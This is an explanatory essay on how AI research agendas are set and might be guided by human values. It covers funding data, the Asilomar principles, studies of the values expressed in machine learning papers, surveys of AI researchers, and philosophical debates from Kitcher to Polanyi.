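# Directing AI research by human values: specification, funding, review and public participation

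## How AI research agendas are set

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers design, build and study computer systems that carry out tasks such as recognising images, holding a conversation or proving theorems. The field has far more open questions than its researchers can pursue at once, so people have to choose among them. These choices set the research agenda, which is the set of questions that a field, funder or laboratory works on and the money and people that each question gets.

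Money and people belong in the definition because an agenda can change while the total budget stays the same. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the research at American universities, had about $7.18 billion in its research account in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculated that within that total, funding for the directorate for technology and partnerships had grown by 46 per cent, while funding for the social sciences had fallen by 40 per cent.

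Directing AI research by human values means setting research agendas according to what people consider important and worth pursuing or protecting. Other factors also shape these agendas, including curiosity, profit and rivalry between countries.

### Where the idea was stated

The best-known statement of the idea is an open letter announced on 11 January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, had held a private conference in Puerto Rico before the letter, with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*). The letter's signatories observed that the field had so far "focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose" and recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial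 as they grew more capable (Future of Life Institute, 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). More than 11,000 people have signed, including several who ran or later ran large laboratories, such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook.

The letter came with a longer document that listed possible research directions in computer science, law and economics. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), placed the duty to ensure a beneficial outcome on AI researchers themselves. Within a fortnight of the conference, its organisers also had money to fund work on the listed questions. On 15 January the entrepreneur Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's call, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against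 autonomous weapons.

Two years later, a second conference, at Asilomar in California, produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). The first is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The second is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use.

In *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2017) interviewed experts about the first principle, including its use of the word "beneficial". Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, agreed with the goal but objected that the word means different things to different people, and that it is rarely possible to benefit everybody. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, liked the word partly because of this ambiguity, since anyone who uses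 it has to say what the benefit is, who gets it and what takes priority.

Four terms in their exchange recur in the literature. A *value* is something a person considers important and worth pursuing or protecting, such as privacy or the relief of pain. It can differ from what the person wants at a given moment, as when someone who values their health wants a cigarette.

*Specification*, the subject of Lin's first complaint, means stating a value precisely enough to rank one research project above another. "Improve health" is too vague to rank a program that reads scans for rare cancers against one that answers questions about common infections. A goal such as "prevent the most deaths among children under five for each dollar spent" would allow a ranking, provided that somebody supplies the estimates.

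His second was about *aggregation*, which means combining many people's differing values or rankings into one decision. If patients rank privacy above speed, hospital managers rank them the other way round, and a funder can afford only one design, somebody has to turn the two rankings into one choice.

A *stakeholder* is a person or group that research may affect or that has a recognised interest in it. In that example, the patients, the managers and the nurses who would use the program are all stakeholders.

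### The path of one project

Suppose a university team wants to build a medical language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. Nurses at rural clinics would describe a patient's symptoms, and the model would advise whether the patient needs to see a doctor that day. Before anyone can use the model, the project has to pass several points where somebody could stop or change it.

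First, a funder settles its priorities, before the research team has written anything. For an American public agency, the president proposes a budget and Congress decides it. Congress rejected the cuts proposed for NSF for fiscal 2026, according to a George Mason University budget summary. The agency then divides the money by theme. NSF's *Summary tables* for its fiscal 2027 request list AI among the themes, which the agency says support the administration's priorities. *Super Intelligence*, the web page for one of NSF's focus areas, includes American leadership and economic competitiveness among the agency's aims. Congress can attach instructions to the money, but they are not always followed. By Widder's count, six NSF directorates have fallen by more than the 5 per cent limit that Congress set. Private foundations and individual donors can act with fewer formalities, as Musk's grant shows.

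The funder then issues a call for proposals, a public invitation to apply that sets the eligible topics, the size of the grants and who may apply. Conn's article discussing the first Asilomar principle ended by announcing a call for technical research and other projects that would make AI robust and beneficial to society. The clinic team's project might fit such a call, but if the call were for AI in manufacturing, the team would have to recast the project or wait for another one.

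The funder then assesses the proposals through merit review, usually with other researchers as the judges. Reviewers may ask whether the method is sound, whether the team can carry it out and whether the result would interest the field. They can choose only among the proposals submitted, so whoever wrote the call has already limited their options.

Once it has a grant, the team needs computing power, because large language models are trained on thousands of specialised chips. Private owners hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field. Public programmes offer some access. NSF has announced state and regional hubs to give researchers, students and educators more access. In another project, led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, NSF put up $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77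 million for open AI infrastructure. If the clinic team cannot get enough chips, it can build a smaller model or adapt one that a company has already built. If it adapts a company's model, it may be unable to inspect the choices that went into it. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

Then the team tries to publish. Large conferences are unusually influential in AI, and the biggest, NeurIPS, drew about 26,000 people in 2025. Conference reviewers decide what counts as a contribution. If they prefer a high score on a standard test to a careful trial with forty nurses, the team will learn that, and so will graduate students choosing their next topic.

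Hiring also shapes future research agendas. A university department that appoints the team's doctoral student as a professor gains someone who may work on clinical AI for thirty years and train others to do so. If a company makes the better offer, it will probably choose the student's next research question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations and 23 per cent in industry or government. The sample came from people who had posted papers online, so the survey probably missed many company researchers who do not publish. They also described AI research at the time as "becoming rapidly privatised".

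Inside a company the same project would meet the same choices, but mostly from the company's own staff.

| Choice | University team with a public grant | Company team |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Legislature and funding agency | Board and executives |
| Call for proposals | Agency staff | Usually none; managers assign or approve projects |
| Merit review | Researchers elsewhere, then agency staff | Managers and senior researchers |
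| Computing power | University, public programme or company donor | Managers, who weigh research against products |
| Publication | Conference and journal reviewers | Managers first, then reviewers |
| Hiring | Academic departments | Team leaders and executives |

Corporate law, ownership and competition can all influence a company's research agenda. Anthropic, an AI developer, describes an unusual legal structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in order to sell shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic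 Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a plan centered on using AI to improve AI, with a claim that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. This is one commentator's interpretation, but it shows how competition can drive a research priority even at a company with a written public purpose.

### Company and public money

Nobody publishes a single figure comparing company and public spending on AI research. The closest comparison for one country and one year is the United States in 2021. Companies with ten or more employees funded $29 billion of AI research and development in the country that year, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency that surveys research spending. Stanford HAI's running total of federal AI grants and contracts rose by about $2.4 billion over the same period. Companies therefore outspent the federal government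 by roughly twelve to one, and the gap may be wider because the federal total includes contracts for goods and services as well as research.

Funding for American research as a whole is less lopsided than funding for AI research. Adjusted for inflation, business funded an estimated $592 billion of research and development in 2024, four times the federal government's $148 billion, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. The federal government still pays for more basic research than business does, but its lead is shrinking. Between 2012 and 2023, the business share of basic research funding rose from 21 to 35 per cent and the federal share fell from 52 to 41 per cent, according to figures quoted by the Association of American Universities.

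The US government and private investors have both spent more on AI since 2021. Stanford HAI counted about $5.9 billion in federal AI grants and contracts in 2024. The health department provided about 42 per cent of the grant money and NSF 38 per cent, while the defence department accounted for 74 per cent of spending on contracts and similar agreements. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, fourteen times what the federal government had spent on it in the twelve years to 2024. That ratio overstates the gap in research spending, because private investment also covers other costs, such as data centres and sales staff.

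Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The figure does not separate research from the cost of running models for customers. By comparison, NSF spends $700 million a year on AI researchers and infrastructure, according to AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). NSF's own budget tables for fiscal 2026 list slightly lower AI totals of $636 million and $655 million.

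In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to speed up science with AI, so its budget is not simply extra money for research on AI itself. On the day of the announcement, the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

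Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's data, 87 came from industry and one from academia. But universities wrote 68 per cent of the AI publications in 2024 whose authors' affiliations were known, and companies wrote 11 per cent. Government grants could do a good deal to change which papers are published, but a government that wanted to change which large models are released would have to deal with a handful of firms.

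### Three separate questions

People often conflate three questions about AI and human values: which research to do, how to do it ethically, and what values a finished AI system should follow. The Asilomar principles address the first and third. The principle about beneficial intelligence concerns the goal of research, while the tenth principle is that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should align with human values. Researchers call this problem value alignment.

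The confusion is understandable because alignment is itself a research topic. The research that the signatories of the 2015 letter recommended included work on making AI systems do what people want. The computer scientist Susan Craw, whom Conn interviewed, suggested that the first principle might better refer to creating beneficial research, which she thought was the better-defined idea.

The answers can differ for the clinic model. Suppose that nurses and patients asked for the tool, no cheaper remedy exists, and the finished model gives careful advice and indicates when that advice is uncertain. The team chose a good project and built a good system, but its research was still unethical if it copied thousands of patient records without permission.

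In another version, the team obtains consent, protects the records and builds the model just as carefully. But the clinics already have a one-page checklist that works just as well, and patients are dying because there is no ambulance. An ethics committee could find nothing wrong with how the team ran the study, even though the money would have done more good elsewhere.

A project can also be the right one and be conducted well, but produce a model that has learned from past decisions in which staff took some patients' pain less seriously than others'. The model then gives the same patients the same low priority, so the failure is in the values that the finished system follows.

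In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) would leave goals and priorities to stakeholders, and hypotheses and methods to researchers. They concede that a choice of method can involve a value judgement, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would do serious harm. The clinic team faces that choice when it decides how many seriously ill patients the model may wrongly send home before the trial has to stop. Heidari and Mohseni think stakeholders and researchers sometimes need to settle such matters together.

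## Which values AI research serves now

Some values already guide which AI research gets done, whether or not anyone decided they should. Scholars have looked for these values by reading papers closely, using software to classify large numbers of abstracts, and asking researchers what they think.

These methods can give different answers about the same people. Suppose the clinic team took on its project because rural patients were dying of treatable illnesses. In a survey, the team members would probably give that reason. But they want to publish at a machine learning conference, so they write an abstract about how their model beats earlier models on a standard test, and they mention the patients only once, in the introduction. A person who read the whole paper would find that mention, but software that classified only the abstract would record performance as a value and miss the patients.

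Surveys have a different weakness, because researchers can state priorities that they don't act on. For example, a researcher who works on ad targeting can say that AI research should prioritise healthcare. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't.

### What authors write in their papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), is the best-known close reading of the values in AI research papers. It covers 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two leading conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The papers were published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. For each one, Birhane and colleagues noted how the authors justified the project, which qualities of the work they presented as good, whether they considered harmful consequences, and who employed and funded them.

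The researchers labelled the values expressed in each sentence of the papers and identified 59. The most frequent included performance, novelty, efficiency and generalisation (whether a method also works on new data or tasks). Values related to users' rights and ethical principles were rare. Only 15 of the 100 papers connected the project to a need in society, and one discussed its potential for harm.

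Birhane and colleagues also found closer ties to technology companies and elite universities in the later papers. The share of papers with at least one author from a company more than doubled over the ten years. They argued that the field's favourite values were not neutral, because authors usually defined them in ways that helped to centralise power. For example, if performance means the top score on a very large dataset, the groups with the most data and computing power have an advantage.

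Because the sample consists of highly cited papers, these figures reflect the work that other researchers built on. They are a good guide to what the field rewarded, but not to what a typical researcher was doing. A general training method can collect thousands of citations from people working on unrelated problems, while a good paper on triage in rural clinics may collect thirty. The sample is also dated, since its newest papers are from 2019, the year before NeurIPS first asked authors to write about the broader impact of their work.

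### What software finds in abstracts

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of analysis on a much larger scale in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They collected 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 from 86 conferences and journals in 32 subfields of computer science. Three of the researchers first read 100 abstracts and settled on ten values, including performance, novelty and efficiency, but also societal implications and a category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics.

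Two of the team then labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, twelve from each conference or journal, and used some of them to build a classifier for each value based on lists of words and phrases. Jiang and colleagues also gave a large language model a few examples and asked it to label the sentences, but the word lists did better on at least five of the ten values.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the flagged sentences that really express the value. Recall is the share of the sentences expressing the value that the classifier manages to flag. The formula is

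F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

so a perfect classifier scores 1. The ten classifiers scored between 0.71 and 0.88. If precision and recall were both 0.71, then 29 of every 100 flagged sentences would be mistakes, and the classifier would also miss 29 of every 100 sentences that it should have caught. That is good enough to compare whole subfields, but not to judge a single paper.

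In AI subfields such as computer vision, authors emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. This agrees with what Birhane and colleagues found by hand in a sample less than a two-thousandth of the size. The emphasis differed in other areas of computer science. Authors in computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency and performance. Those in fields that border on other disciplines, such as computational biology and human-computer interaction, were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty or efficiency.

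Over the ten years, seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI researchers now state their values more clearly. That seems reasonable, since a change in priorities would more likely make some values rise and others fall.

Two features of the method make novelty look more important and social need harder to see. Authors seldom call their work novel outright, so the labelling scheme also counts phrases such as "propose a technique" as expressions of novelty, though many computer scientists write that phrase out of habit. The ten values came from the first 100 abstracts, so a value that people hold but rarely write about was unlikely to make the list. The list does include societal implications, but Jiang and colleagues did not publish the overall share of abstracts that mention them. Their study therefore supports the older finding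 about performance and novelty but does not update the 15 per cent figure.

### What researchers say when asked

The University College London (UCL) survey of summer 2024 reached a far broader group than researchers with famous papers. O’Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The published response rate of 7.6 per cent counts the 7,595 who started the survey. The team analysed only the 4,260 completed surveys with a ticked consent form, or about 4.3 per cent of the people emailed. The survey was in English only, and 81 per cent of respondents were men. A quarter worked in the United States and 8 per cent in China.

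A majority of respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Most respondents worked outside industry, so this is largely criticism of companies by outsiders. Only 3.9 per cent of answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned the concentration of power, 3.2 per cent the pursuit of profit and 2.1 per cent technology companies as such. People agree with a statement more readily than they think of it themselves, so the opinion is probably widespread but strongly held by few.

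When asked how governments should change AI funding in different areas, respondents favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. These preferences fit the benefits they expected. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 75 per cent of respondents thought AI could improve access to education, 72 per cent that it could make jobs easier and 57 per cent that it could improve access to healthcare.

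O'Donovan and colleagues reused several questions from the Office for National Statistics' 2023 survey of the British public, which let them compare their respondents' answers with the public's.

| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Expect no positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
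| Three most chosen harms | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime | The same three |
| Fourth most chosen harm | Less social interaction | Worse customer service |

The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the members of the public all came from one. However, the team found no substantial differences between researchers based in the UK and the rest. Public opinion may also have changed since 2023. King's College London later reported that more than 40 per cent of people were limiting their use of AI, and that many saw its uses but worried about its downsides.

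Agreement between researchers and the public on AI's harms may matter more for choosing research than their disagreement about its benefits. If both groups worry most about disinformation, personal data and cybercrime, a funder could support work on these problems without first settling whether AI will be good for the world overall. But more than a third of the British public expected AI to have no positive impact, so a programme built around the benefits researchers expect would begin without those people's support.

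### When researchers want the public involved

Upstream participation means involvement in choosing what to research, and downstream participation means involvement in how people use the results. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the fuller report on the survey, summarizes the finding: "Researchers want the public involved downstream, not upstream."

Other answers help to explain this preference. The team found that researchers tend towards a deficit model of the public, the belief that people mistrust a technology because they do not understand it. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask the public which projects to fund. Researchers' worries also centred on what happens after a system leaves the laboratory. Nearly a quarter of the answers to the open question mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, while 0.1 per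 cent concerned a lack of public involvement.

These percentages depend on how the team sorted 3,718 written answers. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team tried automated methods, then went back to coding by hand, which captured the range of answers better. She also noticed that few of the people who wrote about misuse explained who would misuse what. Some may have meant criminals, and others careless employers or armies. The difference matters to a funder, because research on detecting forged videos would not help with an employer who relies on a bad hiring program.

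O'Donovan and colleagues found some evidence of a division of moral labour, in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses. However, two thirds of respondents accepted that developers should answer for what their systems do in the world. Respondents seem willing to accept blame for the consequences of their work while still wanting to choose that work themselves, and many would like industry to have less say in the choice.

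Members of the wider project have since reported more enthusiasm for public involvement. In a session description for UKAIRS, a British AI research event, they wrote that while presenting their results in 2025 they had found "an enormous appetite" for it among AI researchers, developers and decision-makers. People who attend a presentation about public involvement probably like the idea more than most, so the survey is the better guide to researchers in general. Both findings could also be true if the attendees mostly had downstream involvement in mind.

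### General AI and safety research

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked more directly what the field should aim for in a survey with 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77 per cent prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The other 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. Several leading companies have made AGI their stated aim, so the result suggests that most respondents have different priorities from those companies. However, the wording made the first option fairly easy to choose, because few people would openly reject an acceptable balance of risk and benefit.

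AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about safety research several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Seventy per cent said society should give more priority to AI safety research, defined as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities, up from 49 per cent in 2016.

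But respondents did not have to say what should get less, and someone who wants more safety research may also want more of everything else. Another part of the survey suggests that this is a real difficulty. When Grace and colleagues described the worry that an advanced AI system would do exactly what people asked for rather than what they wanted, more than half of the respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

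AI Impacts and UCL, which ran the two large surveys, have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts asked researchers to put probabilities on events such as human extinction, as though they had special knowledge of the future. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that rough guesses are still informative, and notes that her 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 per cent, against about 4 per cent for UCL's. AI Impacts also paid its respondents and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong opinions about risk would have less reason to reply. Its method is stronger on these points, but UCL's has the advantage of reaching people who do not publish at the top conferences.

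The two surveys' different results on catastrophe can both be right. In UCL's, about 3 per cent of the answers to the open question named existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In AI Impacts', between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. A researcher may put a 10 per cent chance on catastrophe and still name disinformation when asked for a single worry.

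Wording also affected the answers about speed. Tech Brew reported that four in ten respondents to the UCL survey disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent agreed. When Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress would make people most optimistic, 35 per cent chose slower than the current rate and 39 per cent chose faster. A funder could make the profession look cautious or impatient by quoting only one of these results. Both surveys predate the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed opinions.

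### From what authors write to what research does

A paper can serve a social need that its authors did not mention or even consider, so the study by Birhane and colleagues does not show that 85 per cent of influential machine learning research serves no social need. For example, a paper about shrinking language models until they run on a cheap laptop might discuss efficiency and never mention patients. A clinic team could then use the method to give nurses a model that works in a village without a reliable internet connection.

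A reader can just as easily make the opposite error and count a paper that helped nobody among the 15 per cent. Its author might open with the number of children who die of malaria, test a program on an old set of images and never show it to a health worker. The true share of useful papers could therefore be higher or lower than 15 per cent. To estimate it, somebody would have to trace papers to their eventual uses and ask what the same researchers could have achieved with the same money on another project.

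The text of a paper is better evidence about how researchers choose projects. Researchers stress what they expect reviewers to reward, and if that is performance and novelty, they have a reason to pick projects that promise a new method and a high score. Such a project may meet a need, but only if the need involves a problem on which high scores are possible. Researchers would be more likely to study a common disease with a million labelled scans than a rare one with two hundred.

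The inference is stronger for harm, because a method can help people even if the paper introducing it never mentions them, but readers can't learn about a method's dangers from a paper that omits them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the findings of Birhane and colleagues to argue that the AI research community may be predisposed to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms, which would mislead a government that waited for published evidence before acting. Birhane and colleagues' sample supports this claim for the field's most influential papers. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because researchers who study harms may publish at other conferences and be cited less.

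Many researchers surveyed want more work on healthcare, education and safety, yet AI papers are mostly about performance and novelty. One possible explanation is that employers, funders and reviewers reward something other than what researchers personally value. Academic and industry researchers give similar answers to some questions, which fits this explanation. In the UCL survey, 47 per cent of academic researchers and 43 per cent of those in industry thought that companies should need explicit permission to train models on someone's text or images. O'Donovan and colleagues began by assuming that researchers can influence the direction of AI, but came to think that private capital and national security may have more influence.

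The other explanation is that researchers who answer surveys care more about society than researchers who don't answer them. The final sample included about 4 per cent of the people emailed, so the UCL data cannot rule this out. Comparing each respondent's answers with that person's own papers would help show which explanation is right.

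## The case for and against directing research by values

Researchers may want more work on health and safety than their papers show, but that alone doesn't prove that anybody should change the research agenda. The papers might help people indirectly, or an attempt to improve the agenda might make it worse. The argument for directing research by human values needs four premises:

1. Money, researchers and computing power are scarce. Anyone who chooses some questions leaves others unanswered, so the choice already expresses a view about what matters.
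2. The choice affects people who have no part in it.
3. Somebody can find out what those people value, accurately enough to guide the choice.
4. Institutions can steer research without losing more than they gain.

A person could accept that the choice expresses values and affects outsiders, yet still want to leave it to scientists. They might doubt that anyone can tell what the public values, or that funders can act on it competently. Later sections test both doubts against what funders, ethics committees and public panels have done.

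Medical research shows why many people find the first two convincing. Kitcher (2013) writes in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* that a few rich countries do most of the research on human disease, and that they mainly study what makes their own citizens ill. He thinks diseases that are equally easy to study should get research money in proportion to the deaths or disability they cause. By that standard, many diseases of the world's poor get a hundredth of their fair share or less, and the children who die of them have no say in the budgets.

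### Values in questions and values in evidence

Many philosophers of science have defended a value-free ideal since the middle of the twentieth century. Douglas (2021) explains in *The Rightful Place of Science* that its defenders allowed social and ethical values to influence which projects scientists choose, but wanted to keep those values out of decisions about what the evidence shows. Someone who objects to directing research by values on the ground that science should be value-free could therefore hold this ideal and still agree that choosing questions expresses values.

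The ideal is right about something important, as Douglas accepts. A funder may pay for a trial of a malaria drug because it wants children to live, but that wish is not evidence that the drug works.

Her criticism concerns the point at which a scientist decides the evidence is good enough. Evidence almost never proves a scientific claim conclusively, so a scientist almost always risks accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Philosophers call this inductive risk. Standards such as precision and successful prediction help a scientist judge how strong the evidence is, but whether it is strong enough to act on also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

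Suppose the clinic team's model wrongly sent home one seriously ill patient in 200 during a trial, but the trial was so small that the true rate could be one in 50. To decide whether the model is safe, the team has to weigh the harm of sending sick people home against the harm of leaving the clinics without help for another two years. The same evidence would be enough for a model that only sorted requests for library books, because its mistakes would do much less harm.

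Douglas considers several ways for scientists to avoid this judgement. They could report the evidence and leave the conclusion to others, but then those others would have to learn to interpret it, and scientists would still have made similar judgements earlier in the study. They could also wait until they were almost certain, but this would guard only against false claims and ignore the people harmed while scientists wait to announce true ones.

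Douglas's opponents would still let values guide the choice of research, so the argument for directing research does not depend on who wins this debate. But both sides agree that a value can never count as evidence for a result. Douglas's example is Trofim Lysenko, whose influence on Soviet science under Stalin she calls catastrophic and attributes to social and political values.

The choice of questions can also distort the evidence. Douglas describes research on fertilisation and on the origins of tool use in which sexist assumptions led scientists to examine only some of the data or overlook other explanations, without having to invent any results. Similarly, a funder that paid only for studies of the clinic model's benefits could get accurate papers that together give a misleading picture of it.

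### Well-ordered science

If values are going to guide the choice of questions, somebody has to say whose values and how. Kitcher's answer is an ideal that he calls well-ordered science, in which research priorities match what informed representatives of all perspectives would agree on. He first set it out in a 2001 book, *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. The philosopher Dale Jamieson summarised the imaginary procedure in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility*, a review of the book:

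1. Representatives with different preferences meet, with the aim of reaching a consensus.
2. They learn what research could achieve and what the others need, and revise their preferences.
3. They list the problems they want research to address and give each a weight.
4. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success.
5. A disinterested arbitrator uses the weights and estimates to draw up several possible agendas.
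6. The representatives vote for the agenda that best reflects the community's wishes.

Suppose the experts give the clinic model a 60 per cent chance of preventing 100 deaths a year, and research on a new vaccine a 5 per cent chance of preventing 2,000. The vaccine research would prevent more deaths on average, 100 a year compared with 60 for the clinic model, but it would probably prevent none. The experts' estimates don't settle how much risk to take, so the representatives have to decide. Kitcher thinks they might sometimes prefer the long shot.

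Kitcher considers science well ordered if real institutions make roughly the choices that this hypothetical meeting would have made, however they arrive at them. He doesn't want anyone to hold the meeting itself. He means this standard to avoid both "vulgar democracy", in which uninformed majorities set the agenda, and elitism, in which scientists or their funders do.

Kitcher revised the ideal in a second book, *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). The new definition, quoted by Jung, Kaiser and Seide, refers to problems that would be "endorsed by an ideal conversation, embodying all human points of view". According to Brown's review of the same title, Kitcher had originally let scientists judge which questions were significant before the representatives began. In the later version, a question is significant because the ideal conversation would select it. Kitcher also extended the ideal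 to decisions about when to accept results and how to apply them.

Kitcher's conversation includes foreigners and people not yet born. He asks why anyone would divide the world's population by nation for this purpose, rather than, say, by the size of people's tax bills. As practical steps, he suggests that researchers survey the state of science and its most promising openings, and also survey human needs, including those in countries too poor to fund much research. A representative group would then study both surveys and try to balance the available resources.

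Jamieson's main objection is that a fair procedure might not produce the results Kitcher wants. For example, a research policy might greatly benefit everyone except the very poorest, who become so slightly worse off that they hardly notice. Kitcher thinks well-ordered science would not make the worst off poorer, but Jamieson sees nothing in the procedure to stop the representatives from choosing this policy. If Kitcher rejects it anyway, he is judging the agenda by its results rather than by the procedure that produced it.

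Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, argues that a more basic difficulty is that nobody can know what the ideal representatives would decide. They have to consider every interest in the world, present and future, and produce a complete list of projects with a level of support for each. Even Kitcher's principle that money should follow the burden of disease does not clearly follow from the procedure. The representatives might instead give priority to the worst-off patients, or put equal effort into two diseases even if one is much harder to cure. No such principle would help them compare medicine with cosmology. A real panel of citizens could not stand in for the ideal one, because its members would not understand every line of research or be devoted to one another's wishes.

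Kitcher argues in his defence that people need an ideal to know which way to go. Larroulet Philippi, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, replies that people can recognise less discrimination as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like.

An imaginary vote also lacks some of the advantages of a real one. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, notes that one traditional argument for democracy is that taking part improves citizens' characters, which can't happen if nobody takes part. He adds that people have a right to decide how to use their own property, which matters for donors and companies that pay for research themselves. The philosopher Manuela Fernández Pinto argues in *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* that Kitcher paid too little attention to how commerce has changed research. This is a serious gap for AI, where companies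 release most of the notable models.

Even Kitcher's plans for real citizens give them little power. He proposes small citizen juries that would learn from the inside how science works and report back to the public. Richardson, in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, objects that these groups would mostly pass on information and occasionally arbitrate, when democratic bodies should be able to decide important questions. Heidari and Mohseni argue that the authority of ideal representatives' choices comes from people actually deliberating. If they are right, the same concern would remain even if a machine could predict those choices.

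These objections defeat well-ordered science as a way to rank every project, but they weaken the case against neglecting the diseases of the poor much less. Keren thinks this neglect would fail any plausible test of equality. A funder can therefore use Kitcher's two surveys to look for large groups whose needs current research hardly addresses, without claiming to know what an ideal conversation would conclude. So a funder may know enough about people's values to correct gross neglect long before it knows enough to set a whole agenda.

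### Polanyi's case for leaving scientists alone

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that guiding science towards social benefits was impossible, however good the motives. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. Giving each helper a separate pile of pieces would not work, because few of the pieces in any pile would fit together, and giving each a complete copy of the puzzle would make the group hardly faster than its best member. The group does best when everyone works on the same puzzle in full view of the others, so that whenever somebody adds a piece, the rest can look for pieces that now fit. An organiser who directed every move would reduce the group to the ability of one person.

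Scientists can see how research is progressing by reading one another's published results. Each understands only a tiny part of science but can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping areas of competence form a chain from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi thought this allowed scientists to compare the merit of work in distant fields and direct money to the most promising people and subjects. A central planner could not do this as well, because the knowledge needed is scattered among thousands of specialists.

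Planners also need knowledge that nobody has yet. In January 1945 someone asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, on a BBC discussion programme, what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although Einstein had published it forty years earlier. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein could not have foreseen this use when he began, because it depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that others had yet to make.

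Polanyi wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." The two points above make a powerful argument for this view because neither depends on the planner being foolish or selfish. A kinder or more democratic planner would have the same trouble, and so would Kitcher's representatives.

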